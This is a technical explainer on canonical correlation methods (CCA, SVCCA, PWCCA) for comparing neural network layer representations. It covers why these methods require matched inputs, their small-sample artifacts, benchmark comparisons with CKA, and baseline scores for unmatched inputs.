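# Canonical correlation methods for comparing neural networks: why SVCCA and PWCCA need matched inputs, and what to use when the inputs differ

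## Background: activation matrices and the four comparison cases

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A typical neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. The activations of all the neurons in a layer make up the layer's representation of the input.

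Researchers compare representations to find out whether two networks that perform equally well work the same way internally, when a layer settles into its final form during training, or which layer of one architecture corresponds to which layer of another. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applied canonical correlation analysis, an old statistical technique, to this problem. Its method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), and a later variant, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), both correlate the responses of two layers input by input, so each response in one network must be paired with a response in the other. If the networks were run on different inputs, there is no such pairing, and the researcher has to build one or choose another method.

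### Why neurons have no fixed partners

Suppose two networks have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Neuron 17 in a layer of the first network generally does not do the same job as neuron 17 in that layer of the second, because a network's function does not depend on the order of its neurons.

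Reordering a network's hidden neurons doesn't change its output if the weights are reordered to match. Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and η is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the hidden neurons, and replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Since η acts on each neuron separately, η(PW₁x) equals Pη(W₁x). The new output is therefore W₂PᵀPη(W₁x), which equals the old output for every x because PᵀP is the identity. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 such orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and 10^55109 for the image classifier ResNet50.

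A network is equally likely to converge to any of these orderings, as *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The usual random initialisations are as likely to produce one ordering as another, and gradient training that starts from reordered weights ends at the same result, reordered.

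If two networks differed only in the order of their neurons, a researcher could search for the permutation and undo it. Bürgin and colleagues think that separate runs often learn essentially the same features and differ mainly by a permutation, but attempts to pair individual neurons are less encouraging. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different seeds and paired neurons by correlating their activations over the same validation images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at around 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that groups of neurons span the same low-dimensional subspaces in different networks, but that the individual neurons in those groups differ. For example, one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, leaving the sixth without a partner.

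Neurons seem to match less well between language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models from five seeds over the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, averaged these, and subtracted the same quantity for randomly rotated copies of the other models' layers. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, and in the small one 4.16% did. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found 5.7% in small models late in training, and 11.3% when they lowered the threshold to 0.4. These percentages are rough because the threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues admit. But most neurons in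 these models seem to have no close match in the others, however one orders them.

Networks that compute the same function can also differ by more than the order of their neurons. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, successive blocks read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, show that one can rotate this vector and adjust the surrounding weights so that the model computes the same function (some models first need an equivalent rewriting of their normalisation layers). The rotation spreads each old coordinate over many new ones, and no permutation can undo this. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, add that a network can also have duplicated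 neurons, rescaled neurons or extra neurons that cancel out, without any change in its output. They built networks that computed exactly the same function, but the similarities between inputs in one network were nearly uncorrelated with those in another. A low similarity score between two layers is therefore weak evidence that the networks compute different functions.

### The activation matrix and its two readings

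To compare two trained networks, a researcher feeds them a set of inputs, called the probe set, and records the activations of a chosen layer in each. The probe set need not be the training data of either network. Each layer's activations form a matrix with one row for each of the n inputs and one column for each of the layer's p neurons. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses this layout. Others, including Theiss and colleagues, put neurons in the rows, so it helps to check the layout before copying a formula.

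Here are two invented layers, A and B, from two networks. Each has two neurons, and both networks have seen the same four photographs.

| Input | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Dog | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Truck | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The inputs are matched because row i of both matrices comes from the same photograph. Two different inputs can also count as matched if they have a stated correspondence, such as a sentence and its translation. The neurons are unmatched. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) points out that the columns usually come in arbitrary order. Subtracting B from A entry by entry would therefore be uninformative.

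Each row of an activation matrix is the layer's response to one input. It is a point in neuron space, which has one coordinate per neuron. The cat input is the point (4, 5) in A's neuron space and (6, 4) in B's. Each column is one neuron's response to every input. It is a vector in example space, which has one coordinate per input. For example, neuron 1 of A is the vector (4, 2, 4, 2).

Raghu and colleagues chose the second reading. They treat a neuron as its vector of responses over a dataset of m inputs, and a layer as "the subspace of ℝᵐ spanned by its neurons' vectors" (their m is the n used here). This solves the ordering problem, because shuffling the columns of a matrix doesn't change the subspace they span. It also lets us compare layers of different widths, since 50 neurons and 500 neurons both give vectors of length n. But each input is now a coordinate, so the coordinates must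 match across networks. If the third input is the truck for one network, it must be the truck for the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) includes this requirement in its problem statement, where the two matrices hold activations "for the same n examples".

### The linear algebra

*Centring* means subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that a neuron's average activity doesn't affect the comparison. Neuron 1 of A has the column (4, 2, 4, 2), whose mean is 3, so centring turns it into (1, −1, 1, −1).

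The *covariance* of two neurons measures how much they rise and fall together. It is the inner product of their centred columns (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) divided by n, or by n − 1 in some texts. The centred neurons of B are (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1), with inner product 12 and covariance 3. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, here 3/5 = 0.6, which is also the cosine of the angle between the two centred columns.

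The *span* of a set of vectors is the set of all sums of their multiples. B's first neuron is the sum of A's two centred neurons, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (2, 2, −2, −2), and B's second neuron is A's second centred neuron minus its first. No neuron in B matches a neuron in A, but the two pairs span the same plane in example space. In Raghu and colleagues' terms, A and B are therefore the same layer once centred.

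The *singular value decomposition* writes any matrix X as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in example space, and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in neuron space. Σ holds the singular values in descending order, and each one measures how much of the matrix lies along the corresponding pair of columns. For a centred matrix, the squared singular values are proportional to the variance along each direction. Matrix A has singular values 4 and 2, so its first direction accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of the variance. In example space that direction is (½, ½, −½, −½), which separates the animals from the vehicles.

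B has the same two directions in example space, and the same 80%. In neuron space, the main direction of A is its second neuron alone, while the main direction of B is an equal mixture of both neurons. The 45-degree angle obtained by overlaying the two neuron spaces is meaningless, because neuron 1 in A is unrelated to neuron 1 in B.

*Principal angles* extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. Camille Jordan introduced them in 1875, and Harold Hotelling arrived at them through statistics in 1936, in the form of canonical correlations. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors that are each perpendicular to the first vector chosen from their own subspace, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. A floor and a ramp at 30 degrees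 to it share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees, with cosines 1 and about 0.87.

Nobody has to carry out this search by hand. Let S and T be matrices whose columns are orthonormal bases (perpendicular unit vectors) of the two subspaces. Any unit vector in the first subspace is Su for some unit vector u, and any unit vector in the second is Tv. The cosine of the angle between them is uᵀ(SᵀT)v, and the largest value this can take is, by a standard property of the decomposition, the largest singular value of SᵀT. The remaining singular values give the remaining cosines:

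cos θₖ = σₖ(SᵀT)

*Foundations of a Multi-way Spectral Clustering Framework for Hybrid Linear Modeling* (2008) states the result for subspaces of equal dimension, and *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) derives it for unequal ones. *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces* (Björck and Golub, 1973) shows how to compute the angles accurately, and its main statistical application is canonical correlations. For A and B, SᵀT is the identity matrix, so both angles are zero.

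The product SᵀT multiplies each row of S by the same-numbered row of T and adds the results. If row 3 corresponds to a truck in one matrix and a bicycle in the other, the calculation still returns a number between 0 and 1, but principal angles make sense only between subspaces of the same space, with the same coordinates in the same order.

### Four cases

Two activation matrices can have their inputs in common, their neurons, both or neither. This decides where their subspaces can meet.

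| Inputs matched? | Neurons matched? | Everyday example | Space in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Two random seeds on one test set | Example space |
| No | Yes | One network on two datasets | Neuron space |
| Yes | Yes | One network on one dataset, before and after fine-tuning | Both |
| No | No | Two networks on two datasets | Neither |

Raghu and colleagues built SVCCA for the case of two seeds and one test set. Kornblith and colleagues illustrated this case by plotting the CIFAR-10 test images, a standard set of small photographs, along the two main directions of a layer in one network and colouring each dot by its position. They then plotted the same images, in the same colours, along the main directions of a second network from another seed, and the arrangement of colours was similar. This comparison requires the same images in both plots, because each image keeps its colour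 from the first plot.

When one network runs on two datasets, the neurons are the same, so directions in neuron space keep their meaning, but the rows of the two activation matrices don't correspond. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on new data, is less clear-cut. Neuron 17 after fine-tuning developed from neuron 17 before it, but treating them as the same neuron is an assumption that gets weaker the longer training continues. Nandan and colleagues made this assumption when they followed individual neurons through training. They found that over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, 100,000 steps later.

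The training data do not appear in the table. A researcher can feed the same probe set to two networks trained on different data and obtain matched rows. If the networks are evaluated on different data, the rows of their activation matrices come from different inputs, even if their training data were identical.

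## How CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA compute a score, and where the matching of inputs enters

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) has used matched data from the start. *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (Hotelling, 1936) relates one set of measurements to another. Its examples include mental test scores and physical measurements of the same people, the wind at two places at the same moments, and test results for mother rats and their daughters. Each case, whether a person, a moment or a mother-daughter pair, supplies numbers for both sets. When researchers compare two networks, the cases are the inputs.

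### Deriving the canonical correlations

Let X be the activation matrix of one layer, with n inputs and p₁ neurons, and Y that of another, with the same n inputs and p₂ neurons. Both have centred columns. Hotelling's problem is to find a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. If a and b are the weights, Xa and Yb each contain one number per input, and their correlation is

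corr(Xa, Yb) = aᵀC_XY b / √(aᵀC_XX a · bᵀC_YY b)

C_XX = XᵀX/n holds the covariances among the neurons of the first layer, and C_YY = YᵀY/n those among the neurons of the second. C_XY = XᵀY/n is the cross-covariance, which relates every neuron in X to every neuron in Y. Its entry for neuron j of X and neuron k of Y is

(x₁ⱼy₁ₖ + x₂ⱼy₂ₖ + … + xₙⱼyₙₖ) / n

Each product must multiply one network's response to an input by the other network's response to the same input. The pairing enters the calculation only here.

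The next step is *whitening*, which replaces the neurons of a layer with combinations that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Substitute a = C_XX^(−1/2)u and b = C_YY^(−1/2)v. The denominator becomes the length of u times the length of v, so if both are unit vectors, the correlation is simply uᵀMv, where

M = C_XX^(−1/2) C_XY C_YY^(−1/2)

The largest value of uᵀMv is the largest singular value of M, which is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. Hotelling found the later correlations by removing the influence of the first pair of sums and repeating the search on what was left. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018), which introduced PWCCA, takes them all from the singular value decomposition of M, so ρ₂ is the second singular value, ρ₃ is the third, and so on, up to the number of neurons in the smaller layer.

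M can also be written without covariances. Let Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2). The columns of Q_X are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as the neurons of X, and likewise for Q_Y. The factors of n cancel, so M = Q_XᵀQ_Y. Its transpose, Q_YᵀQ_X, has the same singular values. By the rule for principal angles given earlier, the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between the two layers' column spaces in example space.

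This form is also better for computation. Björck and Golub warn that forming products such as XᵀX in single precision destroys information that no later step can recover, so they build the orthonormal bases directly from X and Y. Silent or duplicated neurons in real layers also make C_XX impossible to invert. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the published code for SVCCA and PWCCA, works with the covariances and avoids this problem by dropping neurons with tiny activations and adding a small constant to the diagonal.

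Reordering the rows of X with a permutation matrix P leaves the within-layer covariances unchanged, because (PX)ᵀ(PX) = XᵀPᵀPX = XᵀX, but it changes the cross term from Q_YᵀQ_X to Q_YᵀPQ_X. If we reorder the rows of Y in the same way, the two permutations cancel. The inputs can therefore be in any order, as long as both matrices use the same one.

Replacing X with XA, where A is any invertible matrix, doesn't change the canonical correlations, because XA has the same column space as X. In a network, A could reorder the neurons, mix them by a rotation, or rescale them by different amounts. Hotelling illustrated this with body measurements. Replacing "height to shoulder" and "shoulder to top of head" with shoulder height and full stature doesn't change how the set relates to other sets of measurements.

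### The same activations in a different order

The smallest useful example has one neuron per network and four inputs. Suppose the centred responses are (−3, −1, 1, 3) in both networks. Each neuron has a sum of squares of 20, and so does the cross product:

(−3)(−3) + (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (3)(3) = 20

The correlation is 20/20 = 1. Now list the second network's responses in the order (1, −3, 3, −1). The cross product becomes

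(−3)(1) + (−1)(−3) + (1)(3) + (3)(−1) = 0

and the correlation is 0. The second neuron still has the same four values, with the same mean, variance and histogram. Its network hasn't changed in any way, but the score has gone from the highest possible value to the lowest.

Reversing the order to (3, 1, −1, −3) gives a correlation of −1, but the canonical correlation is again 1 because CCA can give a neuron a negative weight. A wrong pairing can therefore produce a perfect score as well as a zero, and you can't tell from the score alone which pairing produced it.

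### SVCCA: discard the weak directions first

Plain CCA gives every direction equal weight, regardless of how much of a layer's variance it accounts for. Suppose two layers of 200 neurons share 50 strong directions, and the other 150 in each are low-variance noise that is uncorrelated between the layers. The mean canonical correlation is then 50/200 = 0.25, although the shared directions account for nearly all the variance in both layers.

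Raghu and colleagues deal with this in three steps.

1. Take the singular value decomposition of each centred activation matrix and keep just enough of the leading directions to explain 99% of the variance. This uses each network separately.
2. Compute the canonical correlations between the two sets of kept directions. This needs the pairing.
3. Average those correlations to get the SVCCA similarity.

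The kept directions are already perpendicular unit vectors in example space, so step 2 needs no whitening. If the columns of U_X and U_Y are the kept directions, the correlations are the singular values of U_YᵀU_X.

Raghu and colleagues found some evidence that only a few directions in a layer matter. They took a fully connected layer of 512 neurons in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and projected its output onto the top 25 SVCCA directions, found by comparing it with a second network. Without retraining, accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512 neurons.

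The 99% rule has two versions. The main text uses variance, which means squared singular values, but the appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. In the photograph example, the first direction of matrix A accounts for 80% of the variance but only 67% of the unsquared sum. The unsquared version generally keeps more directions, so anyone reproducing a published SVCCA score should check which version the code uses.

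Truncation also makes SVCCA less invariant than CCA. Kornblith and colleagues point out that an invertible transformation leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if the retained subspace stays the same. For example, multiplying one neuron's activations by 1,000 could push every other direction into the discarded 1% of the variance.

### PWCCA: weight the directions instead

Morcos and colleagues thought SVCCA still gave noise too much influence. They compared layers throughout training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then picked the 100 directions that had settled early and the 100 that had settled least. The settled directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the unsettled ones soon lost their correlation with the layer.

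Their remedy, projection weighting, replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. Each canonical correlation ρᵢ belongs to a direction hᵢ in example space, namely the weighted sum of X's neurons that achieves it, scaled to unit length. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the columns of X, the raw weight of hᵢ is

|⟨hᵢ, x₁⟩| + |⟨hᵢ, x₂⟩| + … + |⟨hᵢ, x_p₁⟩|

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. This is large if many neurons respond strongly along hᵢ. Dividing by the total of the raw weights gives weights αᵢ that add up to 1, and the PWCCA similarity is α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … over all the canonical correlations.

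To test PWCCA, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 datapoints. The layers in each pair shared some directions, and the rest contained weaker noise. As the shared part shrank, the plain CCA mean increasingly underestimated it. PWCCA stayed fairly accurate, and SVCCA's accuracy was between the two.

PWCCA is not symmetric, because its weights come from only one of the two layers. Suppose the neurons of X are 9e₁ and e₂, and those of Y are e₁ and 9e₃, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular unit vectors in example space. The canonical correlations are 1, for the shared direction e₁, and 0 for the remaining pair of directions. The similarity is 0.9 with weights from X, where e₁ dominates, but 0.1 with weights from Y. A published PWCCA score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which layer supplied the weights, or that it combined the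 scores from both directions, as Kornblith and colleagues did by adding them.

The PWCCA score can also change when a layer's neurons are rotated. The rotation leaves every correlation ρᵢ the same but can change the weights, because each weight sums the absolute values of inner products, one per neuron. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and the correlations removes this dependence and gives the R² of linear regression, the share of the variance in X that a linear fit from Y explains.

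The weights depend on both networks, even though their formula contains only X and the directions hᵢ, because the hᵢ come from the singular vectors of M, which contains the cross-covariance. A different pairing of inputs would give different directions within X's column space and different weights.

| Step | Network X alone | Network Y alone | Needs the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Yes | Yes | No |
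| Within-layer covariances and whitening | Yes | Yes | No |
| SVCCA truncation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cross-covariance, or Q_YᵀQ_X | | | Yes |
| Canonical correlations and directions | | | Yes |
| SVCCA mean | | | Yes, through the correlations |
| PWCCA weights and weighted mean | | | Yes, through the directions and correlations |

Software will notice unmatched inputs only if the two matrices have different numbers of rows.

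*Introduction* on notebook.community, a copy of the tutorial for the published code, shows how much the summary matters. It compares the second hidden layers, each 500 neurons wide, of two networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both networks processed the same 10,000 test images. As a baseline, it runs the same calculations on two matrices of independent random numbers.

| Summary | Two MNIST networks | Random numbers |
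|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA, keeping 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same two layers score anywhere from 0.41 to 0.96 depending on how the score is computed, so it makes little sense to compare an SVCCA score from one paper with a mean correlation from another. Averaging only the 20 highest correlations particularly inflates the score, and even random numbers reach 0.41 this way.

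Researchers still use these methods. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses PWCCA to compare the layers of speech models with external properties, and defines CCA on n pairs of vectors, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) notes that SVCCA and PWCCA use the CCA projections only for measurement, and instead uses them to align and select representations. Computing the projections requires the same cross-covariance, so the inputs must still be paired.

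### Hidden matching in convolutional and sequence models

So far each row has represented one input, but many layers produce several responses per neuron for each input. A convolutional layer, for example, applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so each filter, or channel, produces a map of activations. The layer's output for one image is a block with height h, width w and c channels. The researcher has to decide what counts as a row and what counts as a neuron before computing a score.

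Raghu and colleagues give two answers. When they compare the same layer across seeds or training steps, they treat each position as an extra datapoint, so the matrix has n × h × w rows and c columns. Positions must then match as well as images. The row for the top left corner of image 12 in one network must be paired with the row for the same corner of that image in the other. This holds for the same layer of the same architecture, because both positions process the same patch of the image.

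There is no natural way to pair positions between different layers, because a position deep in a network covers a larger patch of the image than one near the input, and the maps may differ in size. Raghu and colleagues therefore treat every position of every channel as a separate neuron. This gives n rows and h × w × c columns, so only the images have to match.

Treating positions as neurons greatly increases the number of columns. notebook.community's *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, from the same set of tutorials, compares networks for recognising house numbers on 1,000 test images, using a layer with 16 × 16 positions and 64 channels. The matrix is 256,000 by 64 with positions as rows, but would be 1,000 by 16,384 with positions as neurons.

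Raghu and colleagues made the larger problem manageable with a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each map as a sum of waves. The transform doesn't change the canonical correlations. If the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image, and the earlier layers wrap around at the edges, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix then splits into small c × c blocks that can be processed separately. This solves the computing problem but doesn't increase the number of images.

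The tutorial offers two simpler options for maps of different sizes. One is to average each channel over all positions, which leaves one row per image and one column per channel. Morcos and colleagues did this when comparing image classifiers. Averaging discards where in the image something happened, but it removes the need to match positions. The other option is to enlarge the smaller map by interpolation until its positions line up with those of the larger map, which amounts to creating a correspondence.

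Position matching is easy to break by accident. If a researcher feeds one network the original images and the other mirrored copies, the images still match, but rows that represent positions now pair the left side of each image with the right side of its copy. The score may drop for that reason alone. The 256,000 rows in the example also provide less information than 256,000 separate images would, because neighbouring patches overlap and look alike.

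In language models, the rows are usually tokens. Kornblith and colleagues, for instance, compared translation models over 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. This works only if both models divide the text into the same tokens, because otherwise the rows don't correspond even when the sentences are the same.

Morcos and colleagues studied how the hidden state that a recurrent network carries along changes as it reads a text one token at a time. They divided the text into stretches of 20 tokens and compared the states at each position with those at the last position. Row i of both matrices came from the same stretch, but from different tokens. Similarity was low until near the end of the stretch. Either the network's own dynamics or the change of token could have caused this, so they repeated the experiment with the same token fed in over and over. The states were now highly similar when the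 repetition began early in the text, but much less so when it began late. Pairing the rows by stretch was legitimate, but the score could not be interpreted without this control.

### Too few inputs

A meaningful score requires matched inputs, and enough of them. With too few, CCA gives any two layers a perfect similarity score.

Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a similarity score s doesn't change when the first activation matrix is multiplied by any invertible matrix A, so that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z). Let X and Y be activation matrices for n inputs and p neurons, both of rank n, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, so all such layers get the same score against Z, whatever they compute.

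The proof constructs a matrix A that turns X into Y. The n rows of X are linearly independent vectors in a p-dimensional space. Adding p − n rows, K_X, that form a basis for everything perpendicular to them gives a square, invertible matrix X′. The same construction extends Y to Y′, and A is X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. A is invertible because it is a product of invertible matrices, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

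In example space, a layer with n independent neurons spans all n dimensions, so any two such layers span the same space. Centring makes the problem slightly worse. The entries of a centred column sum to zero, so all the columns lie in the same space of n − 1 dimensions, and n − 1 independent neurons are enough to span it.

Trouble starts well before a layer fills the space. Suppose X and Y have p₁ and p₂ independent neurons. Together their column spaces can span at most n − 1 dimensions, so they must overlap in at least

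p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1)

dimensions whenever this number is positive. Each dimension of overlap gives a principal angle of zero and a canonical correlation of exactly 1. Pezeshki, Scharf and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical canonical correlation analysis in subspaces*, described the effect in signal processing: with fewer samples than the sum of the two ranks, some correlations equal one regardless of the process that generated the data. For two layers of 500 independent neurons, the numbers are as follows.

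| Matched inputs | Correlations forced to 1 | Lowest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 500 | 1.0 |
| 601 | 400 | 0.8 |
| 801 | 200 | 0.4 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 0 |

Layers A and B from the background section had two neurons each and were compared on four photographs. One of their two canonical correlations therefore had to be 1 (2 + 2 − 3 = 1), so only the other was evidence that the layers spanned the same plane.

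In the house-number example, with 1,000 images and 16,384 columns, each layer would very probably fill the whole 999-dimensional space, and all the correlations would be 1. Flattening a convolutional layer this way avoids falsely matching positions, but it requires far more images, or a truncation first.

SVCCA needs fewer inputs because it compares only the directions it keeps. If it keeps 20 in each layer, 41 inputs are enough to avoid forced correlations. Two full layers of 500 neurons need 1,001 inputs to avoid them, and even then unrelated layers still correlate by chance. In the MNIST tutorial, random matrices with 500 columns had a mean correlation of 0.19 even with 10,000 rows. The tutorial recommends using five to ten times as many datapoints as neurons and computing a baseline at the same size.

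Other scores also have problems with small samples. The theorem does not apply to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs, because stretching some directions more than others changes its value. But *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites findings that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of neurons to samples and can report spurious similarity, and that recording only some of the neurons distorts both CKA and SVCCA.

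### Should the score ignore scale?

The theorem applies because CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property, and there is a good argument for it. The next layer can compensate for such a transformation, as it can for reordered neurons. Replacing X with XA and the weight matrix W with A⁻¹W leaves the network's function unchanged. If the next layer can completely undo a difference, that difference doesn't seem to reflect what the network has learned.

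Kornblith and colleagues reply that A does affect training. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching some directions changes what a network learns and how fast. Their plots of the CIFAR-10 images also showed that networks trained from different seeds develop similar large directions. CCA ignores the size of each direction, so it gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest directions as to two that agree only in their smallest.

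Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go, and which one matters more depends on the purpose.

The invariance is reasonable for studying what a later layer could read out, but a test of whether two networks organise their inputs in the same way should probably take scale into account.

### The layer-identification test

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten image classifiers that they had trained with the same 10-layer architecture but different seeds. They ran all ten on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the inputs matched. For each layer of one network, they used the score to find the most similar layer in another. With a good score, this should be the layer at the same depth. They excluded the output layer, which left nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

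They repeated the test on the encoders of ten translation models, which were transformers with 12 sublayers. Guessing here would succeed about 8% of the time. They recorded activations at four points within each sublayer, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over those points.

| Score | Image classifiers | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
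| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

The inputs were correctly matched in these tests on image classifiers, yet PWCCA did no better than guessing and SVCCA was close to chance. Kornblith and colleagues tried SVCCA with truncation thresholds from 50% to 99%, and none revealed the layer structure. Plain CCA picked the right layer far less often than chance, so it must have systematically favoured the wrong layers.

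On transformers, every method did far better than chance, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points, so the often-cited 99.3% for CKA doesn't settle which method is better. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth are the most similar, which is plausible but not certain for identical architectures.

Later results are more mixed. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets covering graphs, language and images. One test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of the same network get further apart. The correlations between similarity and closeness in the paper's highlighted examples are listed below, where 1 is ideal.

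| Score | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (language) | ResNet18 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| CKA | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

PWCCA was perfect on the graph and language models and nearly useless on the image classifier, much as in 2019. The order of the methods changed again on other tests. SVCCA scored a perfect 1.00 and PWCCA 0.81 at telling apart image classifiers trained with different proportions of random labels. SVCCA scored 0.55 and PWCCA 0.99 at telling apart classifiers that relied on different shortcuts in the training data.

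Overall, the CCA-based measures did worse than those that align two representations, compare similarities between inputs, or compare which inputs are nearest neighbours. But no measure ranked first in every domain. CKA, for example, ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

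## What the score becomes when the inputs are not matched

Suppose one network has processed 10,000 photographs and another has processed 10,000 satellite images, and nothing links each photograph to a particular satellite image. The software returns a score because the counts are equal. With only 8,000 satellite images, it would stop with an error. Cutting the photographs to 8,000 would remove the error, but the pairing would still be arbitrary.

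A researcher can still compute a score by keeping the existing row order, pairing every row from one network with every row from the other, or searching for the order that fits best. In each case, the result is largely predictable without knowing what the networks have learned.

### Rows in arbitrary order

Start with one neuron per network. Let a and b be the two centred columns, scaled to unit length so that aᵀb is their correlation, and shuffle the entries of b at random. The squared entries of b add up to 1, so each position holds 1/n on average. The entries themselves add up to 0, so the products of different entries must add up to −1. There are n(n − 1) such products, so each averages −1/(n(n − 1)). The products of different entries of a also add up to −1. Multiplying out (aᵀb)² and averaging over all shuffles therefore gives

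1/n + (−1) × (−1/(n(n − 1))) = 1/(n − 1)

With four inputs, unrelated neurons have an average squared correlation of 1/3.

For whole layers, the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀPQ_Y, where P is the shuffle. This matrix has p₁ × p₂ entries, and each is an inner product of two centred unit vectors, so its square averages 1/(n − 1). The squared entries of any matrix add up to the same total as its squared singular values. The squared canonical correlations therefore add up to p₁p₂/(n − 1) on average. If Y is the wider layer, there are p₁ correlations, and their mean square is on average

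p₂/(n − 1)

This result is exact as long as neither layer has more than n − 1 independent neurons. The number of independent neurons in each layer is the only property of the networks that affects it. Two identical copies of a network, run on different photographs in random order, therefore have the same expected score as a photograph classifier and a satellite classifier of the same width. So a low score on unmatched inputs is not evidence that two networks differ.

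SVCCA averages the correlations themselves, not their squares, so its baseline is higher than this formula suggests. Kenneth Wachter's work in random-matrix theory describes how the correlations spread out when both layers are wide and randomly oriented to each other. With c₁ = p₁/(n − 1) and c₂ = p₂/(n − 1), and c₁ + c₂ no greater than 1, the largest correlation is close to

√(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁))

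For two layers of 512 independent neurons, the baselines are as follows.

| Inputs | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation | Forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | about 0.19 | about 0.44 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | about 0.65 | 1 | at least 25 |

The MNIST tutorial's random matrices, which were almost the same size, fit this well. Their mean correlation was 0.19, and their 20 highest correlations averaged just below the predicted edge of 0.44. If SVCCA keeps only k directions per layer, k replaces the number of neurons in the formulas, so the tutorial's SVCCA baseline with 20 directions was only 0.04. Even with ten times as many inputs as neurons, as is commonly advised, unrelated layers of equal width still have a mean correlation of about 0.27.

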